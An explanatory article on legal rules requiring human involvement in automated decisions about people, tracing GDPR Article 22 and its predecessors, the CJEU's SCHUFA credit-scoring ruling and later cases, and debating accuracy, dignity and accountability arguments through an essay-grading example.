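# Human intervention requirements for automated decisions about people, and why grading systems may not decide alone

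## What the requirement says and where it came from

A human intervention requirement is a legal or professional rule that allows a machine to inform a consequential decision about a person but not to make it alone. Depending on the country, such rules apply to refused loans, rejected job applications, stopped welfare payments and the grades on exam certificates. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The idea originated in France forty years earlier.

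The rules depend on a distinction between recommending and deciding. A scoring system is software that turns data about a person, or the person's work, into a number, rank or category. Its output is a recommendation if it goes to someone who still has to decide and is free to disagree with it. A decision is the act that fixes the outcome for the person, such as entering a grade on the record or refusing a loan. The same score can be used as a recommendation or a decision without any change to the software.

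### One essay, four arrangements

Suppose a scoring system proposes a mark of 58 for a student's essay, and the boundary for the higher grade is 60. (A mark is the score for one piece of work, and a grade is the result that goes on the record.) The school could do at least four things with the proposed mark.

| Arrangement | What happens to the essay | Does the machine decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
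| Direct recording | The software enters the 58, and the lower grade follows. | Yes |
| Teacher review | A teacher sees the 58, then confirms or changes it. | No, if the teacher really considers the essay |
| Teacher first | A teacher marks the essay; the software then compares its 58 with the teacher's mark and flags a large gap. | No |
| Review on request | The 58 stands unless the student asks for a person to look at the essay. | Yes; a person comes in only afterwards, and only if the student asks |

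A system that records grades directly is clearly deciding alone. Review on request is a less obvious case, because a student who persists will get a person to look at the grade. But the lower grade is already on the record by the time the student asks. A student who never asks, perhaps because nobody mentioned the option, keeps a grade that no person has considered.

The European Commission made the same distinction in a 2020 policy paper on AI, which Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) analyse in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*. In one of the Commission's examples, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, so the software's output has no effect until someone has reviewed it. In another, software may turn down a credit card application at once, provided that a person can review the refusal later. Lazcoz and de Hert call the benefits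 example "human in the loop" and the credit card example "human out of the loop". The right to "human intervention" in Article 22 of the GDPR covers only review after the fact, in which a person reconsiders a decision that a machine has already made.

Teacher review is hard to classify because the teacher formally makes the decision but may not examine the grade. A teacher with a hundred and fifty essays and one free evening may click "confirm" on every one, which in effect records the system's grades directly. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) distinguishes fully automated decisions from partly automated ones, such as a bank employee's decision on a loan after reading a software credit assessment. He warns that many of the risks are similar in both, at least for discrimination. People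 may follow a computer's advice because they lack the time, context or skill to do otherwise, or because following it reduces their own responsibility.

Lawyers therefore look for meaningful human involvement, which means that someone considers the case and has the authority, information, skill and time to change the outcome. A decision made without it is solely automated, even if a person signs it.

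When the teacher marks first, they form a view of the essay before seeing the software's mark, which makes it much easier to believe that a person decided. If the teacher gives 61, the software flags that its own mark differs, and the teacher rereads the essay and settles on 59, the teacher has still decided. But a school policy that the software's mark prevails whenever the two differ leaves all of those cases to the software.

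### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The French data protection act of 6 January 1978 set a stricter rule for judges than for other decision-makers. Judges could not base a decision that appraised someone's conduct on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private organisations could use such processing, but not as the only basis for a decision. The English translation reprinted in *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) uses the word "solely" for this limit, and the French original, quoted in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017), uses "seul fondement" (sole basis). Another section gave everyone a right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

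Other countries did not adopt the absolute rule for judges, but the weaker rule slowly spread. Bygrave counts fewer than a handful of countries with anything similar before the EU acted, including Portugal from 1991 and Spain from 1992.

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data protection directive, a type of EU law that requires member states to pass their own laws along common lines. The first draft stayed close to the French wording and covered administrative or private decisions that assessed a person's conduct solely from an automatic profile. The 1992 draft covered only decisions that adversely affected the person. The rule became Article 15 of the final 1995 version, which dropped the word "adversely". It covered any decision with legal or significant effects that rested solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as performance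 at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

The Commission's reasons included a fear that people would defer to a result that looked objective. Its 1992 commentary, which Mendoza and Bygrave quote, gives an example similar to essay marking. An employer could not reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological evaluation, or use the software to mark and rank applicants on a personality test alone. The Commission wrote that data processing could help, but that "human judgement must have its place".

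Member states implemented Article 15 differently. Belgium prohibited the automated decisions it covered outright. Sweden allowed them until the person concerned opted out. Italy prohibited them in courts and public administration, and gave people a qualified right to object to decisions in the private sector.

Hardly anyone used the rule. Lazcoz and de Hert describe it as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a survey of more than 70 European cases and regulatory documents, found little case law on Article 15, and what they found is a mixed bag:

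- In 1998 France's highest court for civil and criminal matters held that Article 15 did not apply to a computer comparison of physiotherapists' treatments and fees with those of their colleagues, which prosecutors had used in a criminal case. The analysis had not set out to define anyone's profile or personality.
- The French data protection authority found that the national system for university admissions breached the right, and ordered universities to put meaningful human intervention into the procedure.
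- In January 2018, four months before the GDPR took over, the Italian authority found against a car-sharing company that set personalised rates by algorithm. The company was still contesting the €60,000 fine in 2021, when it lost in Italy's supreme court.

Article 15 was neglected partly because of how it was drafted. Bygrave identified four conditions that all had to hold before it applied, most of them ambiguous, and compared the right to a house of cards that common data practices could easily topple. Enforcement was also weak. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, point to fines so low that few companies complied with the directive as a whole. The rule also had little to apply to, since Bygrave thought in 2000 that fully automated decisions of this kind were still far from widespread. It is hard to say how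 much each of these reasons mattered, but the last clearly no longer applies.

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, which should in principle have ended the national variations, and it brought far larger fines. Article 22 keeps the core of Article 15, but one of its changes matters for essay marking. Article 15 covered only processing that evaluated "personal aspects", and a school could have disputed whether the quality of one essay was such an aspect. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna read Article 22 as applying whether or not the processing involves profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as ability or reliability.

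### The three conditions of Article 22(1)

Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. That makes three conditions, and all of them have to hold. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna explain them largely through guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's national data protection authorities sit together. In outline:

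1. There is a decision, meaning a resolution of some matter about a particular person that is formal enough to stand apart from the steps that prepare or support it.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, meaning that no person had meaningful involvement in it; the signature of someone with no real authority or competence to change the result does not count.
3. The decision has a legal effect, such as the cancellation of a contract or the denial of a social benefit, or an effect of similar weight.

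Each condition concerns a different aspect of the 58. While the score is on a teacher's screen awaiting confirmation, it looks like a step that prepares a decision, and the decision comes when the grade goes on the record. That is the ordinary reading, but it is harder to defend when everyone who handles the score afterwards simply follows it, and courts have had to deal with such cases.

Bygrave took "solely" in Article 15 to describe a process in which no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome. The word cannot rule out all human involvement, because people write the software and, as he pointed out, the rule would then apply to nothing. By Bygrave's test, direct recording and review on request are solely automated, and so is teacher review if the teacher confirms every mark without reading the work.

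Whether the condition about effects is met depends on what the essay is for. Article 22 almost certainly doesn't cover a 58 on a practice essay that counts towards nothing, but it is much more likely to cover a 58 that determines the final grade in a subject, and with it the student's chance of a university place. The effect may be significant even if the student only fails to gain something and nothing in their life changes. Bygrave's example, again under Article 15, is a psychological test after which none of the applicants gets the job.

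If any one condition fails, Article 22 does not apply. The GDPR's general duties of fairness and transparency still protect the student, because they apply to the use of personal data whether or not a decision is solely automated. But the student loses the specific protection against a decision by machine alone, which gives organisations an incentive to put a person somewhere in the process and argue that the person's involvement was meaningful.

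The phrase "right not to be subject to" is ambiguous. It could mean a right that people have to invoke, in which case a school could record machine marks until a student objected. It could also mean a prohibition that binds the school from the start, which would protect students equally whether or not they had heard of Article 22. The European Data Protection Board took the second view in 2018, and Lazcoz and de Hert report that most legal scholars agree.

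The prohibition does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a grade has a significant effect, a school may therefore rely on human review on request only if one of the exceptions applies, not simply because it is cheaper than having teachers read every essay.

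### Convention 108+

A similar right exists in a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted *Convention 108+*, a modernised version of their data protection convention, in May 2018. Article 9 gives every individual a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having his or her views taken into consideration", unless a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The convention also includes a separate right to learn the reasoning behind an automated result, similar to the one in the French act of 1978.

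Convention 108+ puts more emphasis on whether the person affected got a hearing, and Article 22 of the GDPR on whether a human took part in the decision. According to the convention's official explanatory report, people should have the chance to show that their data are inaccurate before anyone uses them, or that a profile does not fit their situation. A school would seem to satisfy the convention if it invited the student to comment on the 58 and took the comments seriously before recording the grade, even if the rest of the process were automatic.

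The right itself does not mention a human decision-maker. In 2018 it was probably natural to assume that only a person could consider someone's views. Software can now read a student's objection and write a reasoned reply, so the omission matters more.

The convention's legal force is also still limited because it needs 38 ratifications to take effect. It had 34 on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

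## Why a person should decide

If software can mark an essay and answer a complaint about the mark, a rule that still requires human intervention needs a justification. Some of the usual reasons concern results, for example that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. Others concern how an institution should treat people regardless of the result, and those might hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than any teacher.

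It is less clear what counts as a mistake in essay marking than in most uses of scoring systems. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no later event shows that an essay deserved 61 rather than 58. The closest thing to a correct mark is probably the one a panel of experienced examiners would agree on after discussing the essay. A system is then "more accurate than a teacher" if its marks are, on average, closer to the panel's than the teacher's are.

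### Individual justice

A scoring system judges a new case by patterns in old ones. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that this leaves out a kind of justice that only human judgement can supply. Roughly, the argument runs:

1. Justice sometimes requires an institution to assess a case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.
2. A scoring system can only generalise from earlier cases.
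3. A person can do more than that.
4. So where individual justice matters, a person has to judge.

Suppose the student answers a question about the causes of the First World War by writing an imaginary interrogation of a diplomat, and it covers everything the question asks for. The software was trained on few essays like this, and it proposes a score of 58 because it detects no thesis or conclusion. A teacher might see that the student has answered the question better than most.

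The example depends partly on the software failing to recognise the interrogation. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, the fullest case against such rights, points out that designers can let an algorithm consider all reasonably available relevant information. A better system might recognise the interrogation, and the example would then no longer support using a human marker. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a paper on judicial discretion, separates the worry that algorithms miss informative facts from the view that human judgement is morally superior or more legitimate. More accurate software answers the worry about missed facts but doesn't affect the moral view, which needs separate arguments.

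The third premise also has a problem, at least for marking, because teachers generalise too. A teacher who gives the interrogation 62 relies on a marking scheme and the memory of hundreds of earlier essays. We would think less of the mark otherwise, because two essays of the same quality should get the same mark. Binns recognises this tension and asks how individual justice can fit alongside consistency and non-discrimination. Some students may also get more human judgement than others. If the teacher spends ten minutes on the interrogation and one minute on each of the next thirty essays, only one student has received individual justice.

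Consistency isn't enough reason to let software decide alone, because someone has to decide which cases are alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that where society is already unjust, predictive systems left to themselves have too crude a model of which cases are relevantly similar. If two history essays have equally clumsy sentences, but one is by a student who started learning English a year ago, whether they deserve the same mark depends on whether the exam is meant to test history or English. The school or exam board should decide that, and software that has learned from past marks may just repeat whatever earlier markers did.

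Huq accepts one narrower version of the argument. Statistical evidence about a group seems to him good enough for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, but weaker for findings about what someone has already done. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out and knows only the odds, while a friend walks past and sees that the screen is blue. Only the friend's evidence depends on the screen's actual colour. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, such as a problem with her eyesight. Penalties that rest only on odds do not deter anyone, because a person's conduct does not affect whether they are penalised.

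A grade is a finding about work a student has already done. If a system worked out grades from a school's past results, its students would have less reason to work hard. Software that reads the essay would better preserve that incentive, provided it relies on features related to quality and not, say, length. So this version of the argument rules out some grading systems, but it does not require a human marker.

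### Huq's case for better machines

Huq writes about decisions by the state, mainly in criminal justice and welfare. He considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the whole population, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider social effects. He finds that none of them supports such a right.

Huq argues that where people and machine learning can do the same task, the machine will often make fewer errors overall. He cites, among other evidence, work by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, who estimated that machine-led decisions could cut repeat offending among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%. Huq takes machine bias seriously, but he doubts that returning to human decisions would cure it, since people can distribute their errors just as unfairly and make more of them.

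Huq thinks adding a person to catch a machine's errors often makes things worse. Guay and Parent, and separately Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, found that probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool reduced its accuracy. Huq also points to what happened after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also rose.

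The sentencing example is weaker evidence than it looks. The guidelines did not predict anything, so the change cannot show a loss of accuracy, and Huq concedes that a disparity alone does not prove an arrangement flawed. The probation studies are more relevant, but they concern forecasts of reoffending, and it isn't clear how far their findings apply to a teacher grading an essay.

The same logic applies here, and a teacher's review can reduce the total number of errors when the software makes many but increase it when the software makes few. In an invented example, software grades 1,000 essays and gets 50 wrong. A teacher reviews all of them, corrects 30 of the errors, and changes 5% of the 950 correct grades, or about 48, to wrong ones. The total rises from 50 errors to 68. If the software had got 200 grades wrong, a teacher who corrected and introduced errors at the same rates would have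 corrected 120 and introduced 40, and the total would have fallen from 200 to 120.

In general, if *e* is the share of outcomes that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outcomes that the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

With 5% of grades wrong and a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors, review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 3% of the correct grades. As the machine improves, the reviewer has to become more careful about leaving things alone. (The formula counts every error equally. A school might reasonably mind a wrongly lowered grade more than a wrongly raised one.)

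A cheaper design would let people ask for a review only if they fell just short of the threshold. The student with 58 would qualify. Huq is sceptical of this too. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. Where the rules admit only a fixed list of facts, as in a multiple-choice test, the reviewer has nothing to add. The design can also correct only grades that are too low, since a student who deserved 57 but got 61 has no reason to ask for a review.

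Huq's most interesting objection is that correcting single cases can delay the repair of the system. If the software undervalues essays written as dialogues, fixing it would help everyone who wrote one, including those who never thought of appealing, whereas a successful appeal helps only one student. Huq therefore tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do, to mean at a minimum that the tool does not depend on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. He leaves open what else fairness, privacy and equality would require. The right is weak so far, because industry standards may be low and a student holding a certificate has no way of knowing what data the software learned from.

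Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that treat the flaws of human decision-makers as a reason to prefer machines. They say these arguments miss much of the complexity of both human and machine decisions, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

Huq excludes more decisions than his conclusion might suggest. He thinks machines are inappropriate where historical data are too thin, where nobody has a sound measure of the result (he mentions software that rates teachers), and where the decision involves an ethical or other normative judgment. Essay marking arguably belongs in the last group, because a marking scheme that rewards "perceptive argument" requires the marker to evaluate the essay, and there is no later fact to predict. But Huq also observes that officials who apply a standard over thousands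 of cases tend to develop settled sub-rules, so their decisions rarely surprise a reviewer. Examiners surely do the same. By that reasoning, his case for machines would cover the ordinary essay but perhaps not the interrogation of the diplomat.

He wrote in 2020 that he saw no reason to expect machines to make normative decisions effectively in the foreseeable future. Language models now write fluent evaluations of essays, with reasons, so the limit is harder to defend by pointing to what software can produce. A defence would have to address who has the standing to make such judgements about other people, a question that a system's accuracy does little to settle.

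### Dignity

According to the dignity argument, a person must take part in decisions about people because a solely automated decision treats someone as nothing more than data, which an institution must not do. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones traces how European data protection law came to include a human decision-maker for the sake of dignity, while American law tended to treat computers as a source of fairness and objectivity. Lazcoz and de Hert cite this history and recall the legal scholar Daniel Solove's comparison with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Joseph K. faces an authority that neither reasons nor listens. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) warns that automated systems may overlook a person's circumstances and reduce that person to data points.

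Joseph K.'s tormentors are all human, and Huq makes a similar point about real institutions. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a human decision-maker may respect people less than a machine does, contrary to what the argument assumes. The official may be hurried or hostile, and the person has to expose their failings to a powerful stranger. Huq notes that users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He also complains that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything without a fuller theory, and cites Leslie Meltzer Henry's finding that US Supreme Court justices used the word in five different senses.

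The objection that a human decision is not always more respectful than an automated one applies well to essays. A student whose teacher has already decided they are lazy might feel more respected if their essay were graded by software that has never graded them before. A hurried teacher may also grade essays mechanically.

Still, this mostly shows that people differ in what they find degrading, which is a reason to give them a choice. It would not justify a school imposing the software on a student who wants a teacher to read the essay. It is fairly ordinary for students to want a person to read their writing, whether or not the teacher is the better marker. So the dignity argument can hold even if the software is accurate, but it falls far short of justifying a rule that a person must decide every case, and it doesn't support having a person decide without reading the work.

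In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed on every rationale he considers, including accuracy and dignity. He would replace it with measures that support human agency "before, after, and above the loop". In a school, that might mean that teachers choose the marking criteria, hear challenges to the results, and can stop using the software.

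### Responsibility

Someone should have to answer for a wrong grade. Software cannot apologise or lose its job, and punishing it makes no sense, so it seems that a person should make the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert find two grounds for human intervention in the European Commission's preparatory work for the 1995 directive, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions, and they regard accountability as the more important. On their reading, a person is involved so that the organisation keeps control of its decisions and can show that it complied with the law.

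In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

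Something similar, with lower stakes, could easily happen to a teacher who confirms every mark without checking it. The school bought the software and set the deadline, but when a parent complains about the mark of 58, the record shows the teacher's name. This gives the student the wrong person to blame and the head teacher less reason to ask whether the software is any good.

I think the argument is weak where it moves from "someone must be responsible for the outcome" to "someone must decide each case". Car makers are responsible for faulty brakes without inspecting every journey, and an exam board could similarly take responsibility for machine marks by paying for re-marks and correcting grades.

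This kind of accountability matters because even very accurate software will get some grades wrong. But it rests with the organisation, and a named reviewer adds to it only if they had a real chance to change the result.

### A hearing and reasons

An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq, who takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, calls it perhaps the most powerful example on the other side.

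The argument from contestability generalises from cases like Taylor's. People should be able to challenge decisions that matter to them. A challenge is useful only if whoever receives it can consider new facts and give reasons, and a person can do both. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They note that recent US proposals focus on checking whole systems in advance, and they want the individual right in addition to those checks.

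The lack of a human decision-maker has already affected students. When the International Baccalaureate cancelled its 2020 exams, it estimated grades for 175,000 students partly from past data. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, students could not appeal the predictive part of the grade, the part they most disputed.

Huq replies that institutions often give no reasons. Police officers rarely explain a street stop, and the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without comment. Human minds are opaque too, and the reasons behind a machine decision lie in the choices people made when they designed it. This is all true, but it is a poor excuse when a university place depends on a grade. A student who asks why an essay got 58 wants to know about that essay, which the designers never saw.

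It is harder to say whether a *person* has to hear the challenge. Levitina argues that the final arbiter of an automated decision could not logically be another layer of automation. "Logically" seems too strong, since we let judges review other judges. A separate program can check a student's claim that the software missed the third page, probably faster than a teacher could. But if the student says that the marking scheme is unfair to essays written as dialogues, answering requires authority over the scheme, and a school would be unwise to give that authority to the software whose marks are in dispute.

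Fewer challenges succeed as a system becomes more accurate, but they are still useful. Huq's worry that reviewers may add errors applies here too, but he grants that individual cases may help diagnose faults in a system. Without Taylor's case, for example, perhaps nobody would have looked at how the background check matched its records.

### Reciprocity and mercy

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect arguments about human accuracy to "wear thin" as technology improves, so they look for one that would hold even if machines judged better than people. Their premise is that in a democracy, decision-makers should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions. They conclude that a machine should not judge, however accurate it is, because unlike a juror, it cannot stand trial or imagine doing so.

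Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, answers that role reversal is valuable because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means. Perhaps human judges need to be vulnerable to their own decisions because they would otherwise grow careless or cruel. A machine without that tendency would not need the safeguard. This argument will not convince anyone who thinks that being judged by an equal matters in itself, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the point.

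The argument fits grading badly in any case, because teachers and students have unequal roles by design, whereas jurors and defendants are equals as citizens. Teachers may mark more kindly because they remember sitting exams themselves, but their students will never mark their work in return.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later connected role reversal with mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. In essay grading, a teacher who raises one student's 58 to 60 out of compassion is also unfair to the next student with a 58. Schools can show mercy better by extending a deadline or allowing a second attempt, and a person could make those decisions even if software marked all the essays.

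### What people find fair

Some defenders of human decisions rely on public opinion instead. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, appeals to public trust, and trust may have practical effects. Huq cites research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler that links the chance to be heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards. Nagin and Telep have challenged the evidence for this link.

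Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions, using different scenarios and styles of explanation. Participants seemed to apply much the same ideas of justice as people in earlier research had applied to human decisions. Their concerns included arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. Since the experiments varied the explanation, we cannot tell from them whether the same decision would have seemed fairer from a person.

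In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference called the human-AI fairness gap. The gap may not be the same size for exams, because a litigant meets the judge and can speak, while an exam candidate usually doesn't meet the grader.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time call for decisions by AI, and Huq expects that what seems dehumanising now may strike the next generation as mundane. In the meantime, deferring to public feeling can lead to worse decisions. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. An exam board that keeps human markers to preserve trust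 should at least find out how many wrong grades it is accepting as a result.

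## When a recommendation counts as the decision

The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on automated decisions (WP251) give an example in which an automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation about someone. If a person reviews the recommendation and takes account of other factors before making the final decision, that decision is not solely automated.

On this view, the ban does not apply when a teacher receives the proposed 58, reads the essay and then records a grade, even if the teacher agrees with the software. Confirming marks without reading the essays is not enough, though a real review may require more than reading.

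Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, find this answer too convenient because it assumes that only the last decision matters. A score or ranking that a machine produces earlier in the process might also be a decision, and no human takes part in making it. They wrote a few months before the EU's highest court ruled on this point.

### The SCHUFA judgment

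SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with credit scores. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong.

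SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

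In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The court reached this conclusion by applying the three conditions of Article 22(1).

The court began with the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and under the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.

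The court devoted one paragraph to the condition that the decision be solely automated. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated.

To assess the score's effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, so producing it is itself a decision.

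The court applied "solely automated" to the making of the score, in which no person took part. It considered the bank's behaviour only when it assessed the score's effect, and did not ask whether a bank employee had looked at OQ's application. This is a change from the example in WP251, in which a person's involvement at the end could take the whole process outside Article 22. After SCHUFA, that involvement may not be enough if the outcome nearly always follows the score.

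The court ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in protection. People subject to a solely automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because SCHUFA does not tell banks how it arrives at a score. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

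Like the European Data Protection Board, the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A score that lenders draw on strongly is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether German law authorised the scoring, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide.

Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, read the judgment narrowly in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. They argue that producing the score falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to other factors. They also call the court's premise questionable because credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. The narrow reading fits the court's wording, but the point about contracts is weak. A clause telling lenders to consider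 other factors is not evidence that they do, and the Wiesbaden court had made a finding about what happens in practice.

### One refusal, two decisions

In an Austrian case, a man applied online, through an agent, for an energy contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft in October 2023. He received a welcome email and then, within about a minute, a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier had automatically requested a score from the credit agency KSV1870. A later letter from the supplier suggested that it refused anyone with a score of 400 or higher, where higher means riskier. The man said his score was 403.

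KSV1870 argued that it had provided a "simple recommendation" and had no control over what the supplier did with it. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), rejected the argument. It found that the score was a decisive criterion for the refusal, if not the only one, and that no human could have checked the documents, made a decision and written the message in one minute.

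There were two automated decisions, the score and the refusal, and only the score was unlawful. The supplier could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. It received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that even 30 minutes of human work on each of 6,000 would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 had neither a contract with the man nor his consent. The authority barred it from calculating scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he consented.

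According to noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, the decision was not final and an appeal was likely. The reasoning about cost may also be open to challenge. Almost any organisation with many applicants could say that human review is too expensive, and an exam board with a million scripts could say it more convincingly than an energy company. But exam boards have paid people to mark scripts for generations, so it is hard to call machine marking "necessary". A state school may not even have a contract with its pupils.

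In the same month, the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining credit card refusals to customers who asked about them. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused cards to several customers with good credit, without human intervention. On this account, the company made the refusals itself, so the case doesn't help determine when a score becomes a decision. The website datenschutz notizen nevertheless presents both this case and the previous one as applications of the SCHUFA principles.

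In February 2025, the CJEU again considered explanations, in a case that the Datenschutzbehörde relied on, and ruled that people can ask how an automated decision was made and why it had the result it did. Sending them a complex formula is not enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. For the essay, that might mean telling the student which features kept the mark at 58 and what would have raised it to 60.

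### Proving that the score decided

"Draws strongly" is a test about somebody else's behaviour, and the person with the bad score usually cannot see that behaviour. Lower courts in Germany disagreed about what to do:

- The regional court in Bayreuth, in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), presumed that a business which pays for scores is strongly influenced by them, unless the agency shows otherwise.
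- The higher regional court in Nuremberg, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that a mere possibility of influence was not enough.
- The higher regional court in Bamberg took the narrowest view, in OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). Article 22 applies, on its view, only if the automated decision takes effect directly, without a third party stepping in and deciding on its own responsibility.

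The Bamberg position is hard to square with SCHUFA, where the bank was formally responsible for its own refusal.

Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden ordered the company to reveal more, including how it weighted its criteria. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside on 21 October 2026 because the Dresden judges had not established whether the scores had harmed anyone. But it also made that harm easier to prove. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), claimants need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an unfavourable decision followed soon after, and a court then presumes that the score was decisive.

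Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) had already taken a similar position on harm in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court thought it was enough that such scores can lead to automatic refusals of payment by invoice or instalment. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed. It required an actual decision about this man that the score had decisively shaped.

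The lawyer Beata Hubrig objects to the German ruling in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). People can now find out how an agency weights its criteria only after a refusal, when the flat they wanted has already gone to someone else. She is correct that this makes the right to this information less useful for preventing harm. A new national law on credit scoring was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) describes the law's duty to explain as independent of any harm, but Hubrig expects the same threshold to survive because the law stays close to the GDPR.

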